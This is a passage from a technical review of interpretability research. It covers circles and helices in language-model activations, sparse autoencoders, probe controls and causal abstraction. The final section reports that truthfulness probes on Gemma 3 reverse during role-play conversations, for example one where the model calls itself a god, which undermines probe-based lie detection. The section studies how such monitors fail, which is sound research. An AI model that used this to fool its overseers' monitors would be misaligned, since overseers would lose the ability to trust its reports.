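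An autoencoder could describe a circle with a few directions that span its plane, but most points would then need several directions at once, which the penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expected it to learn many directions in the same plane, each covering part of the circle. To find these sets of directions, they grouped the columns of D by cosine similarity, reconstructed the model's vectors from one group at a time and examined the principal components. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found one for days of the week, one for months and one for years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the whole group was active, so the full shape resembles a cone.

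They also needed a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features plotted together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, would never be active together. A full circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other however we turn the axes. On a unit circle, if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8.

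Taken literally, the definition would break up seven exact points on a circle, because any two of them lie on a line and so form a lower-dimensional part. In practice, Engels and colleagues used graded scores for both conditions, and their three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of the 1,000 groups. The researchers do not know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

### Interventions on date questions

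The next experiment used questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guesses would get 7 and 12 right on average, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot answer the questions.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the first five principal components at the day's token to a point on a circle, (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) for day α. They then moved this point to another day's position and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components, but that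 comparison is biased towards the circle because replacing only those components left traces of the original day in the rest of the vector.

They also tested points inside and outside the circle. In Mistral, the predicted day depended mainly on a point's angle, whatever its distance from the centre. Times between days also fell in order, with "very early on Monday" lying towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

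These results show that the model can use the plane to identify the day in the question, but they don't show how it adds two days to it. It might rotate the point by two sevenths of a circle, or it might identify the day from the point's angle and add the two days some other way.

### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a calculation that uses curves in more detail. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens and gets no direct information about their length in characters. It has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and judge whether the next word fits. On test texts with widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted the breaks well by the third line.

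Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three components. A linear probe could still predict the count from the vectors after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. This is possible because a helix such as (t, cos t, sin t) advances steadily along one axis while it winds around it, so a linear probe can read t from that axis alone.

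The curve gives the model finer resolution than a line would. With 150 counts on a line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish or the largest would need a very long vector. Normalisation would then remove much of the difference in length. The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart using six dimensions, whereas giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150.

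To detect the end of a line, some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width. A circle shows the principle. Put count i at angle iθ and width k at angle kθ, and turn the widths back by εθ. The dot product of the two is then

cos((k − i − ε)θ),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide. If each quantity were a single number, their product would simply grow with both and have no such peak. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths have cosines of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices, the best-matching pairs have cosines close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width.

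One such head is not enough, because its output can be nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Several heads with different offsets add their outputs, and the sum traces a curve on which each number of remaining characters has its own position. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from those that do not. On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

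The count comes mainly from attention in the first two layers. Five heads in the first layer estimate it with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97. The heads estimate the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply by a typical token length of about four characters and correct for unusually long or short tokens. The output of each head in the first layer lies roughly along a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together.

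Gurnee and colleagues tested this account with interventions. Deleting the count's leading components in an early layer had a large effect on prediction only when the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters, the limit was 50 and the next word was "aluminum", which did not fit. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the vector with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. They also predicted that the symbol "@@" would cause a mistake in ordinary text, because some of the counting heads attend to it in files that record changes to code, where counting should start afresh. Inserting "@@" into the prompt drew these heads' attention away from the last line break and disrupted the prediction, while most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

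This is much stronger evidence of use than the shape alone, although how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width remains unknown. A neater curve also does not necessarily make a model better at the task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared ways of training a model with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights. Training on line-breaking left an average error of 4.6 characters, compared with 7.3 for training towards an idealised helix. Yet the helix-trained version had the better geometric alignment over counts from 20 to 300, with an R² of 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the task-trained version and 0.18 for the original model.

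### Circles from the statistics of text

Some of these shapes may come from how often words occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word2vec and similar systems, which learn only from such counts. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The embeddings then approximate the leading eigenvectors of a matrix M with entries

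Mᵢⱼ ≈ ln(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

Suppose that for weekdays this number depends only on the distance between the days. Let it be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for days one apart, 0.3 for two apart and 0.2 for three apart. Each row of the 7 × 7 matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. Now give day j the value cos(kωj), where ω = 2π/7 and k is a whole number, and multiply by the matrix. The days n places before and after j have equal weight, and

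cos(kω(j + n)) + cos(kω(j − n)) = 2 cos(kωn) cos(kωj).

Every day's value therefore changes by the same factor, which makes the cosine pattern an eigenvector. The same holds for sin(kωj). The eigenvalue is

λₖ = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(kω) + 0.3 cos(2kω) + 0.2 cos(3kω)],

or 3.20, 1.25, 0.44 and 0.20 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Mean-centring removes the constant pattern, k = 0. The first two principal components are then the sine and cosine for k = 1, which hold 66% of the remaining variance and give day j the coordinates

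0.60 (cos ωj, sin ωj).

The seven days of the week are evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. The patterns for k = 2 and k = 3 go around two and three times per week, with radii of 0.36 and 0.24, and add ripples in further dimensions.

The symmetry guarantees sines and cosines, but whether the days appear in calendar order depends on the values. If days three apart had the value 0.6 and neighbours only 0.2, the largest circle would place days three apart side by side. The real days of the week may also depart from the symmetry, since Saturday and Sunday have much in common.

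Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on months and historical years. For both, the association falls roughly exponentially with distance in time, and the predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings and language model vectors. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. A linear probe can still recover the year because a weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, and each added wave improves the approximation.

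They also removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia matrix. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, excluding "May", which has other meanings. This is because words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The smooth eigenvectors resemble those in the maps of memorised graphs, and here too the vectors reflect relations between pairs that never occur together in the data.

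The proofs cover word embeddings, but a language model also adapts its vectors to context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder in later layers. The theory applies less directly to character counts, which no word in the text names, but similar algebra produces their ripples. Gurnee and colleagues started with points on a circle, each similar only to its near neighbours, and kept the five leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix. The result was a rippled curve like the model's.

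If text statistics can produce a circle, a model may have one before it can use it to calculate, as GPT-2 does. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, which can answer questions about months. The model represents months on a circle, but when asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for different tasks, with features that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12. A feature with period 10 places numbers on a circle by their last digit, so the calculation still uses circles, but they represent numbers in base 10 rather than months. This is compatible with the earlier interventions on Llama 3 8B, because moving the point on the calendar circle can change which number enters the sum.

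### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

Engels and colleagues found circles with sparse autoencoders, but the method may miss many others. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. It can use a small fixed group of directions that span the space containing the curve, an approach they call capture. Three directions 120 degrees apart would do this for a circle. The point at 60 degrees is the sum of the unit vectors at 0 and 120 degrees. Alternatively, it can tile the curve with many directions, each active on a short stretch, such as one direction for each day of the week.

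They trained autoencoders of five types on vectors from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many directions it took to reconstruct each known curve. The number was well above the dimension of the space containing the curve. The autoencoders had mixed the two solutions, using many overlapping directions that were each active on part of the curve. On the curve for calendar years, most autoencoders had learned some directions that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who inspected one of these directions alone could easily miss that it belonged to a curve.

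Bhalla and colleagues also question grouping directions by cosine similarity, because directions that span a plane can be perpendicular and those for distant parts of a curve may have low similarity. They instead fitted an Ising model, which estimates whether two directions tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for the other directions. In a test with three directions each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising model and a simpler measure of joint activity both separated the three concepts clearly, but cosine similarity did not. The test covered only nine directions, however, and cosine grouping did find the weekday circle in GPT-2. Applied without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

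They interpret the smooth change in a model's output between two points, such as the centres for Wednesday and Thursday, as evidence that these curves matter. This change is weak evidence for a curved shape, because a model's probabilities change smoothly along any continuous path, including a straight one.

### Steering along a curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. The paper calls this implicit estimate of the distribution a belief. The model's internal vectors for means from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, formed one curve, and those for different standard deviations formed another at a right angle to it. When the mean of the list jumped from 300 to 700, the model's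 predicted mean followed quickly, but its predictions also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear probe for each mean, and these probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked worse the further along the curve it was applied, as expected if the direction that separates neighbouring means changes along the curve. They then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average vectors for 300 and 700. The new predictions were centred on 500, but their variance was too large. When they followed the curve instead, the predictions stayed much closer to the target distribution.

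The normal distribution does not itself require this curve. With a fixed standard deviation σ, the log probability of a number x is

ln p(x) = μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²) + a constant,

where the constant does not depend on x and the softmax cancels it. The rest changes linearly with the mean μ, so averaging perfect logits for means of 300 and 700 would give exactly the right logits for 500. The excess variance must come from how the model departs from this ideal. A likely place is the tails of the distribution, where the probabilities are tiny and training gives the model little reason to get them right. The experiment shows that straight steering has side effects in this model, which is a weaker claim than that beliefs of this kind have to be curved.

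### Whose shape is it?

Arithmetic poses a further problem because the quantities in a calculation depend on one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit may find a shape that belongs to the product 21. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested four claims separately: that a quantity is decodable, that its vectors form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to that quantity, and that the output depends on it. They had three models (Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-J 6B) add and multiply numbers from 0 to 99, and examined the vector at the equals sign before the answer. Each test case combined a model, a task, a layer, a quantity and one of three ways of preparing the vectors.

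89% of the cases were decodable without any preparation. Where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value) or a torus (a combination of two circles). The ribbon includes the ordinary helix as a special case, so this refines earlier reports of number helices. Of 1,330 shapes, 19% counted as the quantity's own and 81% as inherited from related quantities. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

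Kumar and colleagues used a strict test of ownership. They measured the evidence for a shape, relative to a smooth curve without periods, before and after removing the directions of related quantities, and counted the shape as owned only if this evidence increased. A shape whose advantage fell from 1,000 units to 900 would still fit far better than the smooth curve, but would count as inherited. The result for the last digit of a product was also predictable, because its average vectors are weighted averages of those for the product itself. The 81% therefore depends heavily on the rule and does not measure the share of shapes that vanish when the related directions are removed.

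The interventions are easier to interpret. Accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on average when all the directions found by the probe were deleted, and by 7.7 points when only those occupied by the shape (at most five) were deleted. Owned and inherited shapes affected the output about equally often, in 41% and 42% of cases. These tests show that the directions matter, but they cannot show that the model uses the shape's curvature because they do not move a vector along the shape.

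### Whether curves count against linear features

Defenders of linear features reply that a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. A circle lies in a plane, and a model can add vectors in that plane to those of other features, just as it adds vectors along single directions. Chris Olah discussed the distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024. According to the LessWrong post *one dimensional vs multi dimensional features*, he uses "one-dimensional" to describe the structure of the feature itself, regardless of how many coordinates the model's vectors have. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in that each occupies a small linear subspace, and call them non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

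A stronger reply is that a curve can be built from many directions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten autoencoder features, with two or three active at a time, closely reproduced the curve of 150 character counts. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. They had failed to find the mechanism with probes alone, partly because they did not yet know that the model represents the current count and the line width separately, and they used the features to work out where to look. There is also no obvious shortage of room for so many directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that, when few features are active at once, a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons and later layers can still read them linearly.

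Describing a boundary head with features makes the explanation more complicated, because each pair of count and width features has a separate interaction, whereas a rotation describes all of them together. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. But they could draw the curve only because they knew which number it represented, and for most concepts nobody has a comparable numerical scale.

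The linear view could also become impossible to refute. In the comments on the LessWrong post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author takes the strong hypothesis to mean that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into directions with specific functions. A mechanism that is hard to break down this way would be evidence against the hypothesis, but one could always rescue it by defining "feature" more vaguely.

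The weekday experiment rules out at least one version, in which each of the seven days has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Adding the vectors for Monday and Thursday would then leave both days present. On a circle, the sum points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday and is less than half as long as either vector. Mistral's answers followed the angle even at such points inside the circle, so the days are not seven independent features in that plane. But many overlapping directions in the same plane would give the same result, because they describe exactly the same vectors.

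## Networks that behave alike but differ in geometry

Several studies have tested geometric methods where the right answer is known, using small networks trained on chosen tasks, untrained networks, and randomly assigned labels. Principal components and similarity scores can barely detect something that a network computes perfectly, while flexible probes and maps can find structure that the network does not have.

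### Two features computed equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent features of the same input. The simplest network had four hidden layers and received a list of zeros and ones. One output had to give the value of a single input, A. The other had to give

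(W + X + Y + Z) mod 2,

which is 1 if an odd number of these four inputs are 1. The remaining inputs were noise. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much more slowly, but by the end it reported both perfectly on new inputs.

The researchers then predicted the units of the last hidden layer from each feature's value and calculated how much of the variance the feature explained. Both outputs are computed directly from this layer, so the two features play the same role from there on. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on what the results mean for neuroscience.

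Variance grows with the square of length, so a ratio of ten to one in variance requires only about three to one in length. A tenfold difference in length has a much larger effect. Suppose a network represents two independent features a and b, each equal to −1 or 1, by the vector

h = (10a, b).

The first coordinate, 10a, has variance 100 and the second, b, has variance 1, so a accounts for 100/101 of the total, or just over 99%. The next layer can still recover a and b exactly by dividing the first coordinate by 10. An analysis that keeps enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance would keep only the first and discard b.

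Similarity scores miss b in the same way. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two networks, then correlates the two sets of distances. In this example, the squared distance between two inputs is 400 if they differ in a, plus 4 if they differ in b. If all combinations of a and b are equally common, these squared distances have a correlation of 0.99995 with those in a network that represents only a, and 0.01 with those in a network that represents only b.

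In the trained network, accuracy on the easy feature was perfect with only the two leading components, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until Lampinen and colleagues kept at least four. Removing the leading components reduced accuracy more on the easy feature than on the hard one. This resembles the earlier result for Pythia-1B, which answered science questions as well as before without its ten leading components. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into still later components.

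### Why the hard feature takes up less variance

Part of the difference comes from the order in which the network learns the features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the difference shrank. Networks that behave the same on training and test data can therefore differ in geometry because of their training history.

The rest arises largely because networks can compute a hard feature in different ways. The simplest case is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. One network could compute "X or Y" and "X and Y" in its hidden layer and subtract the second from the first. Another could compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" and add them.

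| X, Y | XOR | Hidden vector, first network | Hidden vector, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The first network gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden-layer vector, and the second does this for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No function can turn either set of vectors into the other, because each has lost a distinction that the other keeps. In both networks, XOR explains only a third of the variance in the hidden layer, even though XOR is all that either network computes.

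These two networks give identical outputs for every input, but the correlation between their squared distances is −1, the lowest possible similarity score. Each has a correlation of 0 with a network that simply copies X, so by this measure both resemble that network more than they resemble each other. Lampinen and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in trained networks, where two networks that computed the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Measuring similarity with cosines instead of distances gave much the same results.

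The researchers also predicted the hidden units from all 16 combinations of the hard feature's four inputs, to allow for the different ways of computing that feature. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, and it closed only when the network had learned the hard feature first.

### Other biases and some exceptions

Rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, partly because a binary feature's variance depends on how often it is present. If a feature is present with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the representations of "absent" and "present". If that distance is the same for two features, one present in 10% of examples has 36% of the variance of one present in half of them.

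Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder gives the answers in sequence. On strings of letters, simpler features and those the model had to report earlier explained more of the decoder's variance. On strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket dominated near the output, while the maximum depth of nesting dominated the encoder. A feature can therefore look prominent or minor depending on the layer.

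The preference for easy features is common but not universal. Most image classifiers represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, with more variance than other features, but ResNet networks represented shape with more variance in one of the tasks. Very long training with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout produced a slight preference for hard features. These exceptions rule out a simple correction for the preference, because a feature's variance does not reliably indicate how hard it is to learn. All the networks were small, and their tasks were much narrower than predicting text.

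### What can replace variance

These differences in variance are arguably real properties of the network rather than a bias, and they can affect what is later learned from it. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's hidden vectors, and both features predicted the new label well, the classifiers relied more on the easier feature. The researchers agree that high-variance features matter, and conclude that the bias limits what an analysis can find but does not make its positive findings false.

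Interventions showed that the hard feature mattered just as much to the network's answers. The researchers took the difference between the vectors predicted for "present" and "absent" and added or subtracted multiples of it. This could reverse the network's answer about one feature for every test input, and its answers about the other feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a much smaller change than reversing those about the easy one.

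Whitening, which gives every direction equal weight, would not solve the problem. The last hidden layer has 64 units and the network has two outputs, so at most two dimensions of that layer can affect the answers. After whitening, those two would hold 2/64 of the variance, about 3%, and each of the other 62 would look as important as either of them.

Interventions have a different limit because researchers have to choose what to change. If they choose from the leading principal components, they will confirm the easy feature and may never test the hard one. A strong change to one feature can also override a second that normally contributes to the same answer. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features explain. In the example with two outputs, intervening on *a* would leave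 *b*'s output unchanged, which would show that *a* does not explain all of the system's behaviour.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Random labels help detect probes that have learned the task themselves. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. New sentences mostly contain familiar words, so a probe can succeed on this control task by recognising each word and remembering its label. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

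They tested probes on ELMo, the LSTM model from Ethayarajh's study, using text from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical labels. The non-linear probes in the table have one hidden layer.

| Vectors and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
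| ELMo layer 1, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM, linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on random labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not consistently help.

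The control also changes the comparison between layers. Probes on layer 1 predict parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on layer 2, but those on layer 2 have higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on the identity of the word, which is easier to recover close to the input. The untrained network's results support their caution, because its accuracy is almost as high as that of layer 2 even though it has learned nothing about language from context.

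Selectivity measures what a probe could memorise, so it does not show that the probe solved the real task by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label in every sentence, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label. The paper instead proposes control functions, which keep the real labels and alter the vectors. For example, replacing each contextual vector with one that depends only on the word would show how much the context contributes.

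The language model itself can also learn random labels easily. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt in place of a separate probe and reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would have made prompting the least selective method in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only a probe can learn random labels. A control has to be designed for the shortcut that each method might take.

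*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether activation patching with a vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position, and any advantage of the real probe must come from something else. All 50 real probes at the layers reported in the main text had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

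### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a more ambitious claim than a probe does, namely that a network carries out the steps of a particular algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether two comparisons have the same result:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

A natural algorithm first checks whether x₁ equals x₂. To look for this step in a network, researchers train an invertible map that rewrites a hidden vector in new coordinates, a few of which should hold the result of the first comparison. They use activation patching to copy those coordinates from one run into another, then convert the vector back and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm after the same exchange.

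Most researchers allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that each layer gives different inputs different vectors and that, for every possible output, each layer has some vector that produces it. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from its vector, compute the intermediate result that researchers would credit to the network, and choose a vector that makes the network give the required answer.

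The experiments also tested untrained networks, which the proof does not cover because they do not solve the task. With a non-linear map, the comparison algorithm matched a small untrained network more than 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In trained networks, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network held the result. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared.

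Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduced two people and had one give something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The algorithm picks the recipient from the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training.

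In practice, the maps could not match every algorithm. For one that copies x₁ and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. Their theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists. It does not show whether training can find that map or whether it will work on new inputs. When they tested the maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. This result is the most useful reply to the theorem, because a map should work for new names if it has found the network's own method, but not if it has memorised a table of names.

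Restricting the maps to linear ones also helps, because their accuracy rose during training roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even they may learn part of the task. They would also miss any step that a network represents non-linearly, which is the dilemma in the title. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It performs calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so no simple map could reveal what each step represents, even though every step is systematic. It is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason learned systems tend towards simpler formats.

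A fair test would therefore include maps of increasing complexity, trained and untrained networks, and new names, with results reported for each. A match would be convincing if it appeared only after training and also held for the new names.

### Directions that change during a conversation

The same need for new settings arises with directions for concepts such as truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model yes/no questions with either answer filled in, and the probe had to tell from the vector at "Yes" or "No" whether the answer was factual. For each set of questions, they calculated a margin,

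margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the false answer].

A negative margin means that the false answers lie further in the "factual" direction than the true ones.

Declaring an "opposite day" in the prompt and including a few reversed answers was enough to reverse the first probe, making its margin negative even for basic science questions. The probe may have detected which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained new probes on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

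These probes also reversed, but only on some questions. The researchers replayed two scripted conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it makes mystical claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The accuracy of the model's own answers showed the same pattern. It fell only from 99% to 95% on general questions in both conversations, but from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness and from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras.

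The direction probably kept a fairly constant meaning, something like "true according to the current speaker", while the model placed particular statements differently along it. If the direction had reversed its meaning, the answers to general questions should have changed places too, but they stayed stable. Two further results fit this reading. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as each copy spoke, and science fiction stories presented as fiction had much less effect than conversations in which the model itself seemed to have made the claims. Lampinen and colleagues therefore describe the changes as role-play, not as changes in what the model knows.

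The evidence covers few conversations and mostly one family of models. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the subtler questions too unreliably for the other tests. The probes also read vectors after the answer was in the text, so they cannot show whether the model uses this direction to choose an answer.

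Steering experiments addressed that question only indirectly. In some conversations, pushing the vectors along a direction before the model answered had opposite effects at different points. A lie detector based on such a probe would therefore need testing on whole conversations, including role-play, that were not used to train it. Inserting general questions at several points would help show whether the probe has stopped working or the model has changed its position on one topic.
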